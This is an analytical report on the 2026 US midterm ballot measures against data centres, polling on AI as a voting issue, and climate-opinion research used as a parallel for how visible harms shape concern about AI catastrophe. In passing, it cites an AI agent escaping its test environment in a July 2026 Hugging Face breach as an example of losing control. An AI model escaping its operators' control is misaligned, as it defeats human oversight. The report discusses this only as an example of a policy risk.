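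In 2026 Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium on data centres, and communities around the country turned to local ballots instead, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Early in the year, Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted by 66 to 34 per cent to require voters' approval for large tax deals with developers, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*.

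Some candidates campaigned against data centres. In Ohio, the Democratic Senate candidate Sherrod Brown called his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" (Engadget, *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*). In Pennsylvania, Paige Cognetti reminded voters in an advertisement that earlier industries had taken what they wanted and left a mess behind (Garekar, 2026, *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states*). President Trump, however, said that towns refusing data centres would be "backwards and poor". Some Republicans changed their position. One candidate for governor of Alabama called fears of data centres "bullcrap" in July but was campaigning for strict regulation by October.

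### Forty of 41 measures

Ballotpedia, a non-profit website that catalogues American elections, sorted the measures by type. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local measures. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, including 17 full or partial bans. They rejected 13 that would have helped developers or expressed support for data centres.

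Twenty-one of the 40 were in Ohio. Ohioans approved 15 restrictions and defeated six proposals that favoured data centres, although the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes all 21 as restrictions that passed. Voters in the city of Piqua banned data centres by two to one. They also removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved a Meta project, as WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reports.

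The pollster Alex Lundry, who ran a website tracking the votes, counted 47 measures and 46 defeats for data centres. At least part of the difference from Ballotpedia's count comes from Maine, where he lists seven moratoriums and Ballotpedia lists three. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) also compares the average vote for restriction across types of measure.

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction |
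| --- | --- | --- |
| Advisory vote on whether to have data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power demand | 14 | 71% |
| Rule about procedure that doesn't mention data centres | 5 | 51% |

The side favouring restrictions lost only once, in the last group. In Harwood, North Dakota, about three-quarters of 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing before the city approved large industrial projects.

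These results make the country look more united than it is. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), so many of the votes took place where opponents had already organised. Wilmington, Ohio, counts four times because its voters overturned four rezonings on the same day. The 47 measures drew about 260,000 votes in total, whereas the two main candidates in Ohio's Senate race received almost 4.4 million.

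Lundry concludes that voters say no to a data centre they can picture but are less sure about a procedure. That fits the abstractness explanation, as does a Stockton University poll he cites. In that poll, New Jersey voters split 40 to 40 per cent on data centres nationally, but 52 per cent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 per cent opposed them in their own town.

However, closeness also affects a voter's practical interests. A data centre in Texas gives someone in New Jersey the same chatbot as one near her home, without the noise, so she has a good reason to object only to the local one, however clearly she can imagine both. The towns also differed, since residents fighting a particular project were probably angrier to begin with than residents deciding whether to adopt zoning.

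### Why 23 per cent and 1 per cent can both be right

In the national exit poll, 76 per cent of voters opposed a data centre in their community, including 62 per cent of Republicans, 78 per cent of independents and 87 per cent of Democrats. NBC and CBS both reported the 76 per cent figure, and the Associated Press reported about three-quarters. These results probably come from the same poll, because in 2025 one company polled voters for six news organisations, including those three and CNN, according to CBS News. ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* shows answers from nearly 80,000 people, which is a very large sample.

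CNN reported that 57 per cent of voters in the poll thought AI would mostly hurt society. Some 23 per cent said AI and data centres were a crucial factor in their vote for Congress, and another 33 per cent said they were a major one. But Cygnal, Brent Buchanan's polling firm, found that AI had driven the vote of only 1 per cent.

The exit pollsters asked voters to rate each issue separately, as Pew did with its 16 issues, so a voter could call several crucial. Corruption in government was a crucial or major factor for 90 per cent, the cost of living for 89, the war in Iran for 74 and immigration enforcement for 73. When voters in the exit poll had to choose a single issue, the economy came first, followed by democracy, according to CBS News (2026).

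The exit poll also combined AI and data centres in one item. A pensioner worried about his power bill and a programmer worried about superintelligence could both call that item crucial, whereas in Cygnal's survey the pensioner might have chosen the cost of living. But the combined item matters less than the difference between rating issues and choosing one, because data centres also do badly when a choose-one question mentions them. In a late October survey by TrueDot.ai, 3 per cent named data centres as the most important issue in their vote, ranking them 14th of 15 issues. In an October poll by the New York Times and Siena University, the figure for AI and data centres together was less than 1 per cent.

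Even a rating depends on how pollsters ask for it. TrueDot.ai asked a random half of its 1,952 registered voters how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57 per cent said "a lot" or "some". It began by asking the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33 per cent said yes. OpenAI paid for the survey and presumably preferred the lower number, but random assignment makes the 24-point gap hard to dismiss. Many people will say an issue influenced their vote unless the pollster makes it easy to say that it didn't. The 23 and 33 per cent in the exit poll are probably too high for the same reason.

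A ballot measure avoids this competition between issues, because people can vote to keep a data centre out of town without caring about it more than groceries. That is how voters could reject data centres by three to one while hardly anyone ranked them as their top issue. It also suggests that a direct vote on AI safety rules could succeed despite AI's low rank. Citizens can put measures on the ballot in 23 states, by MultiState's count. But required testing and audits are procedures, and voters liked procedures least in November.

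The local votes are also better evidence of voters' priorities than most polls, since rejecting a data centre can mean giving something up. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation says data centres will have brought $40 billion of investment to the state by 2030. In CBS polling earlier in the year, more people thought data centres would be good for local tax revenue than bad. Some voters must have turned down money they expected their town to receive. Others may have feared that higher bills would outweigh the money, in which case voting no was not a sacrifice.

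### Whether voters were thinking of AI

Three surveys asked people for their reasons. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, written by survey researchers, reports a survey in which 1,000 adults answered in their own words. TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* reports a New York Times and Siena poll of 1,503 likely voters. The third survey is TrueDot.ai's, and the table shows all three.

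| Reason | Talking Points Memo, August | New York Times/Siena, September | TrueDot.ai, October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Water or the environment | 28% | 32% | 13% (water only) |
| Local impact or quality of life | 15% | 21% | – |
| Electricity or utility bills | 10% | – | 23% |
| Strain on the power grid | – | – | 15% |
| AI itself, or the industry behind it | 13% | 18% | 15% |

The surveys differ on whether the environment or the power bill matters more, perhaps because they grouped the answers differently. Their results on AI are much closer, with between one in eight and one in five people giving a reason to do with AI itself. One respondent in the August survey wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment", which is close to what many safety researchers ask for. Others in this group may have been thinking about jobs or deepfakes.

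Views about AI may play a larger role in opposition to data centres than the reasons people give suggest. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. At the webinar that Mills described, the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily argued that wider anxieties about AI had affected how people saw data centres. Buchanan told the webinar that people in his focus groups had called the buildings "soulless". Telling them that data centres also support Netflix and satellite navigation did little to help. They replied that those services already worked and asked why more data centres were needed.

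This link between the two opinions doesn't show which, if either, caused the other. Distrust of AI could make people dislike data centres, a fight over a data centre could make them distrust AI, or resentment of big technology companies could cause both. Only in the second case would an everyday harm have led to broader concern about AI, and that concern might still not extend to catastrophic risks.

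Opposition to data centres also overlaps only partly with concern about AI. If 76 per cent of voters opposed a local data centre and 57 per cent thought AI would mostly hurt society, then at least 19 per cent, a quarter of the opponents, objected to the data centre without holding that view of AI. In the CNBC poll, supporters of Trump's MAGA movement opposed a data centre near their home by 40 to 29 per cent, but 55 per cent of them wanted companies to carry on developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules, and only 27 per cent wanted a pause. Angela Huffman, who helped organise the opposition in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, says she isn't against AI in general. Among all registered voters in the CNBC poll, 52 per cent wanted a pause until Congress had adopted safety rules, but local votes on data centres don't show which voters hold that view.

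### Candidates and the industry's money

Candidates who attacked data centres did well. Brown won by about five points. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa, who promised to halt new data centre approvals, defeated the Republican governor, Greg Abbott. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres also took the governorships of Ohio and Georgia from Republicans.

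Democrats did very well everywhere that year, so many of these candidates might have won without mentioning data centres. Polling by YouGov and The Economist offers a rough comparison group of the kind described at the start of this report. Between May and October, the share planning to vote Democratic rose from 54 to 61 per cent among people living within about a mile of a data centre, and from 53 to 55 per cent nationally. The difference of about five percentage points might be due to living near a data centre, but few people live that close to one, so the estimate is probably imprecise. In the August survey, opponents of data centres were also more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics.

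Some candidates connected data centres with AI as a whole. Jon Ossoff, who won re-election to the Senate from Georgia with 59 per cent of the vote, made the connection in his victory speech. A speech shows what a politician thinks his supporters care about, which may not be why they voted for him. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, told the webinar that the voters he heard felt the world was changing faster and slipping out of their control, and weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing. In TrueDot.ai's survey, too, more people said their vote was affected by politicians who don't listen (28 per cent) than by data centres (23 per cent).

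The industry spent heavily and got little for it. Leading the Future, a political network backed by Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with about $100 million and supported candidates from both parties. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that such groups struggled to turn their spending into victories. In the local contests, technology companies and their allies outspent residents by about 100 to 1, though that figure comes from a group campaigning against data centres. Elon Musk alone spent $474 million on the midterms, but much of it went to Republicans and conservative groups, so their losses can't be attributed to his views on AI.

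The failure of this spending may matter more for long-term AI safety than the ballot measures do. A legislator deciding whether to back safety tests must consider whether the industry will spend millions to defeat her, and after November that threat looks weaker. But she could also conclude that the money failed only where voters were already angry about their utility bills, and that nobody would defend her over a testing requirement.

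### When a zoning rule is enough

*Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) presents the results as a revolt against technology oligarchs. Lundry sees the election as one about affordability, in which data centres were the one cause of high prices that people could vote against. In his view, "this wasn't an AI election". The Cato Institute regards the measures as local land-use decisions that communities should be free to make.

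The measures support the second view. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* describes many of them as targeted, since they apply only to data centres that need more than, say, 25 megawatts of power, or only for 180 days. One measure in Kansas places a ten-year ban on facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot*. Rules like these deal with noise, water and the power supply, and don't require anyone to test an AI model.

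A town that keeps a data centre out avoids the noise, even if the developer builds it 50 miles away. But a model that might escape human control is just as dangerous wherever a company trains it, and the company can train it abroad. Cato points out that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia.

Local opposition could still reduce catastrophic risk if it slowed AI development enough to give researchers more time. It is already considerable, since developers cancelled more than $260 billion of planned projects in roughly the first nine months of 2026. But projects in Ohio that already have permits will mostly go ahead, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). The National Law Review's article adds that existing data centres may become more valuable because they will face less new competition. This could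 benefit the companies that already have the most computing power.

A national halt would be harder to avoid. Senator Bernie Sanders called for one after the election, and Cato opposes it, describing it as a national ban. It is the proposal that most directly links local anger to long-term AI safety, because it would limit the computing power available for training new models. But voters who object to a particular site may not want a national halt. In the New York Times/Siena poll, 56 per cent favoured limits on AI data centres and 38 per cent favoured a total ban on building more. Mamo, the Democratic adviser, warned against treating the local results as a national mandate, because some places want the investment.

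Other proposals deal with AI models directly. At the webinar, Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, called for a federal agency that could evaluate AI systems before release. Persily supported pre-release testing and incident reporting, and said liability law would be inadequate for existential risk. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress, and some have called for hearings or restrictions. But Cato expects Trump's preference for light regulation to hinder broad rules. It thinks agreement is more likely on narrower subjects such as privacy, chatbots and children's online safety.

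Voters' complaints about data centres will be easier to satisfy. An industry group responded to the results with a voluntary pledge to be more open, invest in communities and avoid straining local power and water supplies. Trump has said that developers should compensate communities and provide their own electricity. If companies do these things, many of the people who voted against data centres will have what they wanted, but not those who gave AI itself as their reason, who made up less than a fifth of the public in the surveys.

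## Extreme weather and concern about climate change: an older test of the same idea

Climate campaigners long hoped that floods and heatwaves would make people more concerned about global warming, much as some AI campaigners now hope that lost jobs and chatbot scandals will make people more concerned about AI. *Climate Change Hits Home* (2011), a University of Nottingham press release about a study of flooding, quotes a researcher as saying that such events could change how people see climate change by making it "more real and tangible".

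Extreme weather is the best-studied parallel because social scientists have spent about twenty years testing whether experiencing it makes people more concerned about climate change. They also have an advantage over AI researchers, because people can choose whether to use a chatbot but not whether a heatwave hits them. By matching survey answers with weather records, researchers can compare people who differ mainly in what happened to them.

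### The hopeful result from Britain's floods

*Perceptions of climate change and willingness to save energy* (Spence, Poortinga and colleagues, 2011) used a survey of 1,822 people in Great Britain from early 2010. Of these, 363 said they had recently experienced flooding in their local area. The table compares their average answers with everyone else's. The scale for concern has four points, and the other scales have five.

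| Answer | Flooding | No flooding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concerned about climate change | 3.03 | 2.90 |
| My area is likely to be affected | 3.63 | 3.25 |
| I am uncertain that climate change is happening | 2.27 | 2.56 |
| I can personally make a difference | 3.49 | 3.34 |
| I am prepared to greatly reduce my energy use | 3.65 | 3.57 |

The last row is the closest to what this report calls priority, and its gap of 0.08 points is small enough to be due to chance. Spence and colleagues still concluded that flooding made people more willing to save energy, because they traced its effect through the other answers. For example, people who had experienced flooding felt more able to make a difference, and people who felt that way were more willing to save energy. Together, these indirect effects came to between 0.07 and 0.21 points.

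But the survey questioned people only once, so it can't show that the flooding came before the concern. People who already worry about the climate may be more likely to remember and mention a flooded street. Spence and colleagues tried to allow for this and still called for studies that follow people over time. People who say they are prepared to use less energy also may not do so.

An earlier British study, with data from 2003, found almost no difference between flood victims and other people. The victims mostly saw flooding as separate from climate change and blamed local causes such as poorly maintained watercourses. Spence and colleagues suggest that more floods and much more news about climate change had since led people to connect the two.

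### What the later studies add up to

*How will climate change shape climate opinion?* (Howe, Marlon and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 73 papers and found that the results depended heavily on how researchers measured people's experience of the weather. When researchers asked people whether they had experienced unusual or extreme weather, 27 of 32 papers found a link with opinions about climate change. When they used weather records instead, the results were mixed. Several studies found that hot weather raised concern, but only slightly and briefly. The few studies that tracked changes in opinion over time mostly found little or no effect.

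People's opinions also influence what they notice, which may explain why self-reports give stronger results. *The Role of Personal Experience and Prior Beliefs* (Sambrook, Konstantinidis and colleagues, 2021) describes an American survey about the summer of 2010. In places that had a heatwave, people who doubted or dismissed climate change were 27 per cent less likely to report that the summer had been warmer than normal. Surveys that ask people whether they have seen AI do harm could have the same problem.

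In *A meta-analysis of the relationship between climate change experience and climate change perception*, Xia, Ye and colleagues (2022) combined 302 results from 70 articles and found an average correlation of 0.098 between experience and opinion. They call the influence negligible, which may be too dismissive. If half of a population had lived through an extreme event and half of the whole population was concerned, a correlation of 0.098 would mean that about 55 per cent of those with experience were concerned, compared with 45 per cent of the rest, a difference politicians would notice.

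The true figure is probably lower. Self-reports raised the average, and studies that found no effect seem to have been less likely to be published. Simpler ways of combining the results gave correlations of about 0.05 to 0.06. For floods alone, the correlation was 0.036, which would mean a gap of less than four points in the same invented population.

Xia and colleagues found weaker correlations in studies of people who had been directly exposed to a disaster. They suggest that victims may protect themselves from distress by avoiding thoughts about the cause. This explanation is speculative, but it is still a reason not to assume that a worker who loses her job to AI will become more worried about AI catastrophe than someone who reads about such job losses.

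*Meta-analyses of the determinants and outcomes of belief in climate change* found that values, ideologies and worldviews predicted belief in climate change much better than experience of extreme weather did. The paper drew on 25 polls and 171 academic studies from 56 countries.

### Generators instead of climate policy

When a disaster changes people's behaviour, they may protect themselves without becoming more supportive of climate policy. In a 2023 interview with the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, Peter Howe described a study of northern Californians whose power companies had cut off their electricity in 2019 to prevent wildfires. Compared with similar people who had kept their power, they were more inclined to buy a petrol generator and less inclined to buy an electric car. Their opinions about climate policy and their willingness to pay for measures such as burying power lines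 hadn't changed.

The problem had become concrete for these people, and a generator was a sensible response, though it burns the fuel that causes global warming. A parent who installs a parental lock in response to news about chatbots, or a town that keeps out a data centre, is making a similar choice, but doesn't make the larger danger worse.

Governments don't seem to respond to disasters with climate policy either. *Extreme weather and climate policy* (Rowan, 2022) studied national, international and local policies between 1990 and 2018 and found that neither temperature shocks nor natural disasters led to reforms that would limit climate change. Rowan told the Niskanen Center that he had tried 10 or 11 measures of policy, including the number of climate laws and the price countries put on carbon emissions. He found no effect in democracies or autocracies, or in rich or poor countries.

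Climate policy expanded over those years, but local disasters don't explain when each country acted. Rowan's method would miss a wider effect, such as a German flood that persuaded French politicians to act. It also wouldn't count better flood defences, since he looked at policies to limit climate change.

Galanis (2026) calls the gap between disasters' effect on beliefs and their effect on policy an "attention–policy translation failure". Disasters can increase voters' demand for action, but they can also shift priorities and use up resources. For example, a government that has to rebuild a flooded city has less money for wind farms.

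### Making the connection

Extreme weather may change people's views mainly when they see climate change as a cause. Sambrook and colleagues report that after severe floods in Britain in the winter of 2013–14, victims saw climate change as a greater threat, but only those who blamed it for the floods supported action to limit it.

In *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world*, Cologna, Meiler and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern among 71,922 people in 68 countries. Those who thought climate change had worsened extreme weather in their country were more likely to support climate policies. For five of the seven types of extreme weather, support was not clearly linked to how many people in a country were exposed. There was a link for wildfires and heavy rain, but it disappeared when the researchers accounted for land area and national beliefs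 about climate change.

However, the exposure data covered whole countries and did not show whether a particular respondent had been through a flood. The link between attribution and support could also run the other way, because someone who already wants climate policy has a reason to blame climate change for a storm. Support also depended on what people would have to give up. 82 per cent strongly supported protecting forests and other land, but only 22 per cent strongly supported higher taxes on foods such as beef and dairy products.

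Thomas-Walters, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether attributing extreme weather to climate change affects people's views. In *Communicating the Impact of Climate Change on Extreme Weather*, they randomly assigned 10,813 people in India, the United Kingdom and the United States to read one of six short texts. One was about cheetahs. Another described the damage from floods and heatwaves without mentioning climate change. The other four added a sentence saying that, according to scientists, climate change had made either heatwaves or floods at least three times (or 200 per cent) more likely in 2023.

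Compared with the cheetah text, the four texts that mentioned climate change raised by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points the share of people who thought it had made extreme weather much more likely. About 65 per cent had thought so beforehand. The effect was weaker in India, where 82 per cent already thought so. The description of floods and heatwaves alone also strengthened the belief, by a little under half as much as the most effective texts did, so the sentence about climate change explains only part of the rise.

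The effect shrank as the questions moved from belief towards action. The table shows the results, in standard deviations, for the text that said heatwaves were 200 per cent more likely. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small.

| What the researchers measured | Effect compared with the cheetah text |
| --- | --- |
| Belief that climate change made extreme weather more likely | 0.14 |
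| Worry about climate change | 0.06 |
| Support for government action | 0.03 |
| Clicking a link to learn more about weather in one's region | No clear effect |

The small rise in support for government action came mainly from the United Kingdom. Only 3.2 per cent of all participants clicked the link. Thomas-Walters and colleagues note that they wrote the texts to change beliefs about the weather, not to get people to act, so a stronger message might do more. But they measured the effects immediately, and the effects may have faded within days.

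The experiment did produce spillover. People who read that climate change had made floods more likely also became more convinced that it had made heatwaves more likely, and vice versa. This gives some hope that concern about one AI harm will spread to another. But most people already knew that a warmer climate could cause both floods and heatwaves, whereas few people seem to connect a chatbot that harms a child with an AI system that escapes human control.

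### A danger that already feels close

Climate change doesn't feel far away to many people, although the campaigners' hope also assumed that it did. Reynolds (2024), in *Do we really think climate change is a distant threat?*, summarises a University of Groningen review of 27 opinion polls. In twelve of them, consistent majorities thought climate change was already happening or would happen within a few years, including in their own country and area. In one poll, 76 per cent of Americans, 82 per cent of Europeans and 98 per cent of Chinese respondents said it was affecting their everyday lives. The answers depend on the wording, since only 21 per cent in a British poll said it had already affected them significantly.

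If so many people already feel close to the danger, distance can't be the main reason they do so little about it. Attempts to make it feel closer have had inconsistent results. Of the 84 studies that Keller and colleagues reviewed, 51 were experiments that tried to change how distant climate change felt. Bringing it closer made people more willing to act in some experiments, less willing in others, and made no difference in others. Sometimes the material didn't make climate change feel closer.

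In one study that Keller and colleagues describe, residents of a flood-prone area deliberately kept the danger at a distance to protect themselves from consequences they found overwhelming. In another study, water managers had trouble connecting the concrete problems they dealt with to climate change.

People can see a threat as distant and still support action on it. The Groningen review found that people who expected climate change to have serious consequences for society but mild ones for themselves were among those who strongly supported climate policy. Many Americans see AI the same way, and the climate evidence suggests that this needn't stop them from supporting AI safety policies.

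### What COVID-19 did to other worries

The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers a way to test Weber's idea of a finite pool of worry, because it gave almost everyone a large new worry at once. If people can worry only so much, their concern about climate change should have fallen. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little evidence of a fall. Participants also considered climate change a bigger threat than COVID-19.

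The pandemic affected everyone in Britain, so the survey had no comparison group, and concern about climate change might have risen without the virus. Still, a strict version of Weber's idea predicts a clear drop in concern, which didn't happen.

Attention seems to be more limited than worry. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses* (2023), Sisco, Constantino and colleagues found that as people's attention shifted to COVID-19, they paid less attention to climate change (salience) but didn't become less worried about it (concern).

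The same could happen with AI. News about chatbots and power bills might leave people just as worried about catastrophe but take up time that the public, reporters and legislators would otherwise have spent on that risk. The Zurich experiments can't rule this out, because they mostly measured beliefs.

### Why a flood is a better warning than a lost job

Much of the damage from climate change will come through floods, storms and heat, so anyone who has lived through any of these has seen part of the larger danger. Rowan described such events to the Niskanen Center as "the smaller local impacts of the future climate crisis".

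Losing a job to AI is a different kind of harm from losing control of AI. Both come from AI, but a bookkeeper can lose her job to a program that does exactly what her employer wants. Even if ten million people lost their jobs this way, which would be an economic disaster, humans would still control the programs. Higher power bills are even less like losing control. An AI agent that escapes its test environment comes much closer, because it is already acting outside its operators' control, even if it does little damage. The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face is therefore the closest parallel to a flood in this report.

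Climate change should therefore be a favourable case for the idea that visible harm builds support for preventing catastrophe. If even floods have had only small and inconsistent effects on concern about climate change, job losses and data centres will probably do less to raise concern about losing control of AI.

AI's role in a harm is easier to recognize, though, than climate change's role in a flood. Floods happened long before humans warmed the planet, so a victim can blame a blocked drain instead, and scientists need models to work out how much climate change contributed. People already know that ChatGPT is AI. But someone who blames AI for a teenager's death must still see what a harmful chatbot has to do with a system that nobody can switch off, whereas blaming climate change for a flood already links the flood to the larger danger.

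Even the breach can be explained in a way similar to the blocked drain, because a reader can put it down to careless testing and expect the company to fix it. Engagious told its focus groups about the breach as part of a warning about catastrophe, whereas people who came across the story in the news often had to make that connection themselves.

The design that Thomas-Walters and colleagues used could test how much this matters. One group would read about the breach alone, and another would read the same account plus a sentence explaining that researchers see it as a small example of losing control. Two more groups would read about job losses, with and without a sentence linking them to the same danger. If the distinction between an instance and a shared source is right, the added sentence should have a larger effect on people who read about the breach than on people who read about job losses.

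The climate findings may not fully apply to AI, because 73 per cent of the studies that Xia and colleagues combined used American samples. Climate change has divided Americans by party for decades, which makes their opinions on it hard to shift. The parties' views of AI are newer and may still be easier to change, although they had begun to move apart by 2026.

Climate change also provides a long series of warnings. Howe cautioned that weather more extreme than people have yet seen might still change opinion or policy. If AI systems improve quickly, the next incident after a breach like the one at Hugging Face could be far more serious, and the public would not have had decades of smaller incidents to learn from.
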